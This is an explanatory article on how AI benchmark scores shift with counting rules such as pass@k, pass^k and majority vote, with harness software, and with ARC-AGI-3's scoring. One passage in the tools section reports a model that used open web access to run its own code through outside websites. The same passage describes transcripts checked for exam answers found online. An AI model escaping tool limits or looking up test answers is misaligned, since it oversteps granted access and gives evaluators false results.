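Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark for customer-service agents. They argued that pass@k measures whether a model can find a solution, which is what a programmer with good tests wants, whereas a company that puts an agent in front of its customers needs the same request to succeed every time. In their test, a language model played the customer and phrased the request differently on each attempt. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, and about 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts.

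These scores are long out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but they still show that pass^8 cannot be calculated from the 61% success rate alone. If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance of solving each task on any attempt, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or 1.9%. If it had always solved 61% of the tasks and never solved the rest, its pass^8 would have been 61%. The measured pass^8 of 25% lies between these two figures.

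The unbiased formula is imprecise for a single task with few attempts. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds on eight attempts out of ten. Its pass@8 is 100%, because only two attempts failed. Its pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* presents as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row 16.8% of the time. The formula is correct on average, because the same agent would sometimes succeed nine or ten times out of ten and score far above 2.2%. These errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of tasks.

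### The average run and the best run

Many published pass@1 scores come from one run through the benchmark. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much such scores vary by chance. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for an agent to repair. They tested three models in two harnesses at two settings of randomness and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best run beat the worst by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points by chance alone. Scores still varied with the randomness set to zero, where Qwen3-32B ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, because the software and hardware that run a model introduce small variations.

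For DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, the same set of attempts supports at least four scores.

| How the ten runs become one score | DeepSWE-preview |
|---|---|
| Average of all ten runs (pass@1) | 34.4% |
| Best single run | 37.0% |
| At least one success in five attempts (pass@5) | 52.9% |
| Five successes in five attempts (pass^5) | 15.5% |

Reporting the best run and reporting pass@k both mean taking the best of several results, but pass@k does this separately for each task. A developer who reports the best run chooses one run for all 500 tasks, and a run that was lucky on some tasks was usually unlucky on others. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts solved it, so it raises the score by 18.5 points, compared with 2.6 for the best run.

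Running a model more times makes its average score more accurate, but it also inflates its best score. DeepSWE-preview's runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If such scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs will on average be about 2.3 points above the true average, and the best of a hundred about 3.8. A developer who reports the best of ten will therefore appear to have beaten an identical model whose developer reports the average. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that many claimed improvements are only two or three points, measured from a single run.

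Averaging over many attempts reduces the effect of luck between runs, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 through more than 10,000 attempts each and still could not statistically distinguish their pass@1 scores of 66.5% and 65.4%. When they recalculated the scores on random resamples of the 507 tasks, Opus 5's score usually fell between 62.8% and 70.2%. More attempts at the same tasks would barely narrow that range.

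An average also cannot correct for differences in how two testers set up the test. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own benchmarks, tests most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its mean score for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024 was 55%, with a standard error of three points, while the model's developer reported 65%. Chance is unlikely to explain the ten-point gap, which Epoch AI attributes to settings that the developer did not fully describe.

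Developers also compare their own averages with scores reported by other developers. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic averaged its scores for Claude Fable 5 over five trials but took competitors' scores from the competitors' own documents. Anthropic did not rerun those tests, so each competitor's score followed its own developer's counting rule.

### The Grok 3 chart

The best-known dispute over counting attempts began in February 2025, when the company xAI introduced its model Grok 3. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported a score of 93.3% on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, with "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". This means that Grok 3 attempted each problem 64 times and submitted its most frequent answer, which is easy to identify because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to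 999.

Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the scores under both counting rules. An OpenAI employee had objected that xAI's scores were compared with a score of 86.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini-high that did not come from a vote among 64 attempts.

| Model | Single attempt | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not in the comparison |
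| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

OpenAI's model comes first when all the models are scored on single attempts, but last when only xAI's models are scored by voting. Voting also reverses the order of xAI's two models, because Grok 3 gains 16 points and the smaller Grok 3 mini gains about 9. Grok 3 must therefore have had more problems on which its most frequent answer was right but many of its attempts were wrong.

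Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who had earlier co-written the Codex paper, replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts too. Techedt notes that OpenAI's charts had mainly compared its own models with each other. Mixing counting rules in such charts can also exaggerate a company's progress, but it does not rank the company above a competitor. His complaint about OpenAI is therefore fair, but it is a poor defence of the Grok 3 chart. The label "cons@64" is a weak defence too, because an informed reader can see from it that 93.3 and 86.6 are on different scales, but not what o3-mini-high would have scored with 64 votes. An independent researcher later drew up a chart with nearly every model at cons@64, which was the comparison needed to assess xAI's figures.

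### Several attempts in the announcements of 2026

Developers still publish both kinds of score, with varying clarity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is clear about SRE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. For its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 55.9% and 68.7%. OpenAI's main table of results then uses the single-attempt figures for both. (The same page has a different problem, since its scores are the highest that each model reached at any effort setting.)

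If GPT-5.6 Sol's chance of success had been 55.9% on every task, four attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. OpenAI reported 68.7%, so most of the model's failures were on tasks it could rarely or never do, and further attempts would probably have helped little.

Meta's Muse Spark scored 39.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, when the independent tester Artificial Analysis ran it in its ordinary Thinking mode, according to *Life After Llama*. That put it behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 44.7% and GPT-5.4 at 41.6%. Meta reported 58% in a mode called Contemplating, which would put it well ahead of both. VentureBeat gives two more of Meta's figures for the same exam, 42.8% without tools and 50.4% with them. Contemplating therefore added about 15 points if the model scored 58% without tools, and about 8 if it used them.

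Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* describes the mode as "multi-agent orchestration at inference time", meaning that several agents work on a question before the system gives its answer. The user sees a single attempt, but the process may resemble a majority vote, best-of-n or, if the agents read and correct one another's work, something else. The 58% can be defended because the system produces one answer without seeing the key, which is not true of pass@k. But it isn't comparable with single-agent scores. The fair comparison is with the "deep think" modes of other models, to which Meta itself likens Contemplating.

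### Which measure suits which work

Pass@k suits work in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A programmer with thorough tests can run a model a hundred times, discard 99 failures and lose only the cost of the computing. The same holds for a mathematician whose proofs a computer can check. Chen and colleagues recognised that code completion is different. When a model completes a programmer's code as he types, there are no tests to run and he wants to see one suggestion, so a high pass@100 is of little use to him.

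Pass@k is also nearly meaningless when a model can guess the answer. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so a model choosing at random would score 25% on pass@1 and 99% on pass@16.

Some developers also value pass@k because a large gap between pass@1 and pass@k reveals solutions that a model can produce but does not produce consistently, and further training might make them more frequent. That is a reasonable motive for trying further training, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* cautions that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the model will achieve afterward.

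Pass^k suits work in which every failure does harm, such as a refund to the wrong customer or a cancelled flight that nobody can reinstate. However, it measures success on the same request made k times, and a company's next eight customers will want eight different things. If they bring model A eight tasks at random, the chance that it completes all eight is 0.5^8, or 0.4%, although its pass^8 is 50%. A is still the better choice for most companies because its failures are predictable. A company can find out which half of the tasks A never solves and give those to human staff. Model B might fail at any task, so a person would have to check all of its work. By the same reasoning, GPT-6 Astra may be more useful than GPT-5.4 on the office tasks of Li and colleagues, despite its lower pass@1, if the company can recognise in advance the 29% that Astra never solved.

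The average pass@1 suits a person who asks once and uses the answer they get. A majority vote makes sense when accuracy justifies running 64 attempts, but it needs short answers that a program can match exactly. Best-of-n can handle essays and programs, where no two attempts match word for word, but its score depends on the selection rule as much as on the model.

### Which scores a recount can convert

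A tester who keeps a record of every attempt can recount most of these measures.

| Measure | What the record needs for each task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | Numbers of attempts and successes | One attempt gives a noisy estimate |
| Pass@k and pass^k | The same, with at least k attempts | No direct estimate for a larger k |
| Majority vote | The final answer from every attempt | Answers must be short enough to match |
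| Best-of-n | The full text of every attempt, and the selection rule or its ratings | Outsiders may be unable to run the rule |
| A parallel mode such as Contemplating | Not recoverable from separate single attempts | Needs a rerun |

*Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, shows how many measures can be calculated from good records. It used one set of scores for three trials per task to calculate the average score, pass@3 and pass^3, and then recalculated pass@3 and pass^3 at six other pass marks.

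A published percentage, by contrast, only sets limits on a model's other scores. If a model's true pass@1 is 50%, its pass@8 can be anything from 50% (model A) to 99.6% (a model that solves each task half the time), and its pass^8 can be anything from 0.4% to 50%. These ranges are too wide to rank models, and a majority-vote score cannot be usefully bounded without knowing which wrong answers the model gave.

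xAI could calculate Grok 3's single-attempt scores without a new test, because the 64 answers behind each vote were also 64 single attempts. A cons@64 score for o3-mini-high was harder to get, because unless OpenAI had enough attempts on file, someone had to run the model again.

A recount also depends on the settings used in the original test. Chen and colleagues found that a model needs more randomness to do well on pass@100 than on pass@1, since varied attempts are more likely to include a success. For one of their models, the best setting was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, on a scale where zero means no deliberate randomness. A pass@100 score calculated from attempts recorded at 0.2 is correct for that setting but lower than the model could have reached at 0.8.

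Public records are enough for some of this work. Epoch AI publishes the full log of each of its GPQA Diamond runs, so anyone can see which of the 16 attempts at a question succeeded and what the model answered on the others. It withholds the logs for MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, because of a copyright question. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it shows only the logs for ten public questions. An outsider who wants pass^8 on either full set has to ask Epoch AI or pay for a rerun.

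## Tools and surrounding software

A tester who reruns a benchmark must choose the harness software as well as the number of attempts. On some benchmarks, changing only the harness moves a model's score by ten points or more.

The closest wartime parallel is the British rule of thumb that the pilot of a two-seat fighter got credit for his observer's victories as well as his own. A model's published score likewise includes whatever its harness contributed. But a tester can run the same model on the same tasks in another harness, whereas nobody could repeat a pilot's fights with a different observer.

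### One task from start to finish

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) studied a task in which an agent collects trade records from a simulated web service. The service delivers the records one page at a time. It sometimes fails, sends the same record twice, or mixes rows of totals in with the records. The agent has to submit each true record once.

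The harness first gives the model instructions on what to collect and how many requests it may make. It also provides three tools, which read the task, fetch a page and submit the finished table. A language model can only write text, so to fetch a page it writes a request in a set format. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input.

After several pages, that text is long. A harness can keep all of it, summarise the older parts or save the records to a file. If a summary leaves out records, the model has to fetch them again or submit an incomplete table.

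When a request fails, one harness might wait and try again without showing the model the error, while another passes on the raw error message and leaves the model to work out what to do. Such details can decide the result. In thirty runs of a version with duplicate records, GPT-4o's success depended on whether it tried another page number after asking for page 0, which was one too low. It succeeded in all 14 runs in which it did and failed in the other 16.

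The harness needs a stopping rule. It may end the run when the model submits, or when the model reaches a limit on steps, time or text. A model that has found every record but has not submitted them before reaching the limit scores zero.

The benchmark's original harness did nearly all of this work. It retried failed requests, removed duplicates and totals, fetched every page, and submitted the table. With that harness, seven models submitted identical tables on five versions of the duplicates task, and all scored 1.0 when Zhang, Motaali and colleagues compared the tables with the true records. When the harness left those decisions to the models, four still scored 1.0, but GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero. On the benchmark's published leaderboard, a script that used no language model had scored within a point of the best agents.

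The second harness does not isolate the models' judgement either. Llama collected about 83% of the records when the software wrote the final file, but submitted an empty table when it had to copy the records out itself. Its score of zero therefore reflects its copying more than its handling of errors.

### Scores with tools and without

Developers often disclose one difference between harnesses by reporting separate scores with and without tools, as they do for Humanity's Last Exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, describes the exam's 2,500 questions, which experts wrote to be hard to answer with a quick web search.

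Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes one set-up in which the model could only reason and another in which it could also search the web, open pages and run code. Vellum quotes the results from Anthropic's announcement.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
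| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |

The models rank in the same order under both rules, but tools cut Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 from 4.3 points to 1.4. A chart that mixed the rules could show Opus 5 with tools 2.7 points ahead of Fable 5.1 without them. Vellum considers the gap without tools the informative one, and it is for a reader who wants to know what the model can work out unaided. The 1.4-point gap matters more to someone who will use the model with a search engine, but it is not much larger than the standard error of each score, which is about one point.

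"With tools" can also refer to different settings. A page titled *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the settings for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It could use up to three million tokens (words or word fragments) per question, and the harness condensed the history every 50,000 tokens. Fable 5.1 had a limit of one million tokens and no condensing. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Fable 5.1 leads it by 4.1 points without tools and by 0.3 with them, and Mythos Preview's larger token limit may explain part of why the lead is smaller with tools. According to Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, other leaderboards often mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only questions.

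Anthropic also allowed Fable 5.1 to open only web addresses that had already appeared in its search results or elsewhere in the conversation. In earlier tests, a model that could open any address had been able to run its own code through outside websites. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had Opus 5 check the transcripts for answers that Fable 5.1 seemed to have found on such sites, and marked the confirmed cases wrong.

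That last step is a recount, because the transcripts contain all the information required. But to get a score without tools, the tester has to run the exam again, because a transcript from a run with tools doesn't show what the model would have answered if it had been unable to search.

Tools raise scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. On ArXivMath, a set of 49 research-level mathematics problems, Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards) scored 91.3% without tools and 93.9% with them. On Chartography, which tests the reading of specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% when it could crop the image and analyse it with software. Opus 5 rose from 29.6% to 83.0%, so Fable 5.1's lead shrank from 13 points to about three. The Chartography score without tools is a very poor guide to how well either model reads charts with them.

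A harness can also add more agents. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% with one agent and 93.3% with several, and the older Opus 4.8 at 84.3% and 88.5%. Mythos 5 leads by four or five points when both models use one agent or both use several, but several Opus 4.8 agents narrowly beat a single Mythos 5 agent.

Some harnesses use a second model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top of independent tests when Opus 4.8 answered the prompts that Fable 5 refused, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately.

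### The same model in two harnesses

Tools are only part of a harness. Two harnesses can both let a model read files, edit them and run programs, yet produce very different scores.

Epoch AI reports that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It found much less variation on GPQA Diamond's multiple-choice questions. The average score of OpenAI's gpt-oss there ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the instructions and randomness settings, a difference that was not statistically significant on 198 questions. A model answering a multiple-choice question reads it once and replies, so the harness has few chances to affect the result. When repairing software, it may have to choose dozens of actions, each based on what the harness returned after the previous one.

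*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product. The six leading models in SEAL ranged from 41.0% to 45.9%. Changing the harness therefore raised one model's score by 9.5 points, nearly twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of the six.

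These figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, a company that sells software for coding agents. Morph also reports that adding its search tool, WarpGrep, raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points and reversed the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax 2.5. One model's 9.5-point gain with Claude Code does not show that SEAL ranks the six models wrongly. If the other five would have gained as much, the order would be the same.

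The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, has tested several models in the same two harnesses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite its scores on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness for programming, and 34% in a general-purpose one. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% and 12%. Both models dropped 34 points, so Sonnet led by 22 points in either harness. o4-mini dropped nearly 48 points and so lost ground to both.

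### Model, harness and interaction

Zhang, Xu and colleagues separate these effects by dividing up the variance of the scores. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If every model runs in every harness, then

total variance = model term + harness term + interaction term

The model term is the variance of the models' average scores across harnesses. The harness term is the variance of the harnesses' average scores across models. The interaction term is the remaining variance, which arises because some models suit some harnesses better than others. In the leaderboard example, Sonnet's steady lead of 22 points belongs to the model term, the 34 points that both models lost belong to the harness term, and o4-mini's extra loss of about 14 points belongs to the interaction term.

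They then tested three models with three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each combination ran twice, with at most 50 steps per task. The minimal harness kept the whole history, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool. The improved one summarised old steps, retrieved the relevant ones, explained errors and retried up to three times. The full harness also checked the model's work at each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier point after a mistake.

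| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Average | 53.2% | 58.0% | 63.2% | 58.1% |

The harness averages in the bottom row vary much more than the model averages in the last column. In squared percentage points, the harness term is 16.7, the model term 0.6 and the interaction 1.8, so the harness accounts for 88% of the total variation. GLM-5.1 in the full harness is an example of the interaction. It scored 2.3 points above the 63.2% predicted from the averages for that model and that harness.

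Zhang, Xu and colleagues report different figures, a harness variance of 18.48 and a model variance of 2.37, for a ratio of 7.8. They calculated the variance across harnesses for each model and averaged the results, then did the same for the variance across models within each harness. Both figures therefore include the interaction between harness and model. Without it, the ratio is about 30.

Both ratios depend on which models and harnesses were compared, so neither applies to AI in general. The three models had nearly identical scores, 44.6 to 45.4, on the coding leaderboard used to select them, while the harnesses ranged from bare to elaborate by design. A comparison of three very unequal models in three similar harnesses would have given the opposite result.

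The experiment also found that pairs of models changed places in six of nine comparisons between harnesses, which is weaker evidence than it looks. Six is the maximum for three pairs of models and three harnesses, because each pair can change places in at most two of its three comparisons. But three identical models whose scores differed only by chance would average 4.5 reversals. Two of the six reversals also depend on Kimi K2.6's lead of 59.0% to 58.5% over GPT-5.4 in the improved harness, a difference of one solved task in 200 attempts.

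The gains from better harnesses are more convincing. Every model scored at least 8.5 points higher in the full harness than in the minimal one, and the two runs of each combination never differed by more than a point. The likely reason for the gains, based on the logs, is that models in the minimal harness often found a plausible repair but then ran out of steps or broke another part of the program. The full harness caught failed edits and ineffective tests before the model submitted its work. A better harness can also reduce token use. GPT-5.4 used 18.9 million tokens in the minimal harness and 9.7 million in the improved one, where it scored 3.5 points higher.

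### How far two harnesses agree on a ranking

The harness term raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount, so it makes scores from different harnesses incomparable but doesn't change the order of models within one harness. A reader who wants only a ranking needs to know how large the interaction between model and harness is compared with the differences between models that persist across harnesses.

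Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this in October with 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models, 13 harnesses and nine benchmarks. They estimated how well two harnesses agree when both run the same models on the same tasks:

agreement = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + I + R/n)

M is the variance from lasting differences between models, T the variance from models being better at some tasks than others, I the variance from the interaction between model and harness, R the remaining variance, and n the number of tasks. Both harnesses use the same tasks, so T counts towards agreement. A coefficient of 1 means the two harnesses rank the models identically, and 0 means one ranking gives no information about the other.

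| | Online-Mind2Web | CORE-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 | 45 |
| Models | 13 | 34 |
| Harnesses | 2 | 3 |
| Agreement | 0.151 | 0.852 |
| 95% interval | 0.004 to 0.577 | 0.631 to 0.947 |
| Chance that two models keep their order | about 55% | about 82% |

The last row converts the coefficients into the probability that two randomly chosen models rank in the same order under a second harness, assuming the effects are normally distributed. That probability is slightly above one half on Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites, and about four in five on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers.

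The intervals are wide because each benchmark has only two or three harnesses. But they do not overlap, so the difference between the two benchmarks is better established than the value of either coefficient.

Part of the explanation is how the coefficient is calculated. It compares the interaction with the differences between models, so a benchmark on which the models are far apart can have high agreement even if the interaction is substantial. The same benchmark might have low agreement among five models with similar scores. The type of task probably matters too. A harness for websites must turn each page into text, an image or a list of buttons, and models may differ in which of these they read best. Hardy and colleagues' coefficients cannot separate these explanations.

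Hardy and colleagues also estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks the models themselves, regardless of harness. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated reliability was 0.148, and an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153, because every new task would run in the same two harnesses and favour the same models. Adding a third harness would improve reliability more than adding tasks.

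Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular harness, were much more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994 across the nine benchmarks. Such a leaderboard is therefore more reliable for a company choosing between finished products than for a researcher who wants to know which model is best.

### Whether the harness matters more than the model

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that harnesses often affect scores more than models do when the tasks are long and the models have similar ability. Restricting the claim to similar models makes it much easier to satisfy, because if a tester selects models with close scores, almost anything else that varies will have a larger effect than the choice of model. They acknowledge that the leaderboards used to judge similarity also depend on harnesses.

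The claim fails when the models differ more. R&D World lists SWE-bench Pro scores of 58.6% for GPT-5.5, 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80.3% for Claude Mythos 5. The range of nearly 22 points is more than twice what Opus 4.5 gained from Claude Code. Some of the range may come from the developers' different harnesses, but Anthropic reported the scores for both Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, which are 11 points apart.

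The broadest test, by Hardy and colleagues, covered nine benchmarks. They found a probability of about 50% that models varied more than harnesses, which favors neither. However, they found an 84% probability that harnesses had the larger effect on which tasks an agent solved. Two harnesses can therefore produce similar totals from quite different sets of solved tasks.

A small study of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, suggests that the choice of harness affects scores, but its results are inconclusive. In September 2026, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models in the four harnesses supplied with the benchmark. Changing the harness moved one model's score by as much as 0.267. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another. But each model attempted only 15 tasks in each harness, once each, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks, and it is the largest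 of 18 possible comparisons. The differences were not statistically significant. Harnesses accounted for 2.9% of the variance and models for 0.8%, and most of the rest came from the tasks.

Vendors supplied some of the evidence for the claim. Besides Morph's figures, Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite results from LangChain and Vercel. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, reported a gain of 13.7 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Vercel, a software company, cut its agent's tools from 15 to two, and the agent went from 80% to 100%. Companies have more reason to publish harness changes that worked than ones that didn't. But the results from Epoch AI and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard are independent of these vendors, and they include some of the largest effects.

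Zhang, Xu and colleagues also cite Epoch AI's statement that the harness has the biggest effect on performance. Later in the same article, Epoch AI calls the company that hosts the model "the biggest factor of variance", especially for open models. The software connecting the harness to the model can also affect scores. MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and a standard one.

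The effect may shrink as models improve. Epoch AI found that harnesses mattered most for weaker models, and Anthropic says that harness differences distort Terminal-Bench 4.0 less than they distorted earlier versions, though it gives no figures for the change. Zhang, Xu and colleagues disagree, arguing that a better model makes fewer mistakes but still needs software that helps it recover from them. Their experiment used three models from March and April 2026, so it cannot show whether the gains would be as large for the stronger models released since.

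Making two scores from different harnesses comparable usually requires rerunning the test. A recount cannot convert a score from one harness to another, because the model would have read different text from the first step and might have acted differently. To compare models, Epoch AI recommends running them all in one simple harness, such as mini-SWE-agent. To find out how much each model can achieve, it recommends using leading products such as Claude Code. A model can rank first in one test and second in the other without either result being wrong.

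## Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for the same model

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds reasoning tests, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another. The foundation ran both tests itself, on the same games and with the same scoring formula, so the 37-point gap comes almost entirely from the harness.

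### How the benchmark scores a game

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes turn-based games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, which get harder and must be completed in order. The foundation has published 25 games as a demonstration. It tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and keeps another 55 for a competition.

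Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Their play also supplies the standard for efficiency. For each level an AI completes, the score is

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median count among the people who completed that level. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness for such games, gives this form of the formula from the official scoring program. The technical report prints a version that would allow 132%, but its text also gives 115% as the maximum. An AI that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1% for the level, and one that needs twice as many gets 25%. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. Restarting a level does, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification,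 and Verification* (2026).

An uncompleted level scores zero. The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The benchmark score is the average over all games. The table applies these rules to four imaginary runs through a five-level game.

| Run | Game score |
|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 3 at the human baseline, then stuck | 40% |
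| All five levels, with twice the baseline number of actions | 25% |
| Levels 1 to 4 with half the baseline number, then stuck | 66.7% |
| Levels 1 to 4 with half the baseline number, level 5 with 19% more than the baseline | 100% |

The first run scores higher than the second, although only the second finished the game, so a reader can't tell from a score of 40% how many games a model completed. The last run shows that a model can reach 100% even if it uses more actions than the baseline on the hardest level, because extra credit from easier levels makes up for it. Saving more than about 7% of the actions on a level earns no additional credit.

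To limit costs, the foundation stops a model when it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The technical report calls the effect on scores negligible, since such a slow solution would have earned less than 4% for that level. But the levels come in sequence, so a model stopped on level 2 also can't attempt levels 3, 4 and 5, which carry 80% of the weight. A model that learns slowly at first and plays well later could score much lower because of the limit.

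The formula has also changed. According to *Workspace Optimization* (2026), on 14 April 2026 the foundation replaced the second-best human with the median human as its baseline, raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, and released new versions of 15 games. Anyone with the action counts for each level can recalculate an old score under the new formula for the unchanged games, but the 15 revised games need to be rerun.

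### What each harness lets the model remember

A game can take hundreds of actions, and the model chooses each one in a separate request. The information it has about its earlier moves depends on what the harness sends back to it.

The Standard harness supplies no tools and is the same for every developer's model, except for a change in its prompt. The foundation originally used a short prompt to tell the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn, which let the model leave itself notes. When the foundation tested Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%, it rewrote the prompt to explicitly invite such notes, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The models on the leaderboard therefore haven't all been tested with the same prompt.

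The Provider Adapter uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read. When the history grows too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction.

Suppose a model works out on its tenth move that a blue square opens a door. In the adapter, that reasoning is still available on the eleventh move. In the Standard harness, it is lost unless the model wrote it into its reply, so the model may have to work out again what the square does.

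### OpenAI's two settings in July

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Its developers found this puzzling because the model had solved open problems in mathematics. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders blamed the harness in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026). The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest messages. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so about 42 pictures fit within that limit at one character per cell.

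OpenAI ran Sol again with retained reasoning and compaction, both of which it uses in its own products. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

The starting figure of 13.3% differs from the leaderboard's 7.8% because OpenAI used the 25 public games, while the foundation used the 55 semi-private ones. Both used the official harness. The foundation has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. The technical report calls the public games materially easier, which fits Sol's two scores, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder and states that models should do better on the semi-private set. Without a reliable conversion between the sets, nobody can say what Sol would have scored on the leaderboard's games with the two settings on.

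The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, then the highest score on the leaderboard. The two scores came from different harnesses and different games. In the official results, Opus 5 led by 22 points, 30.2% to 7.8%. But ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that a short testing window allowed only one reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it answers, and that this was High, not Max. The Decoder also suggests that ARC Prize may have reached Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had, which would make the official harness less neutral than it looked.

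François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests and co-founded the foundation, largely accepted OpenAI's argument. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of it, but said general settings available to all of a developer's customers were fair. He conceded that using different settings for different developers created "a potential parity issue", but he could accept this if the settings and cost were clearly reported.

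### GPT-6 Astra in September

Five weeks later the foundation tested Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and what each run cost.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
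| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different rows, each the highest in its column. The two columns differ by 36 points at max effort and 45 points at high effort. The adapter run with no reasoning effort scored 34 points higher than the best Standard run and cost about $2,600 less.

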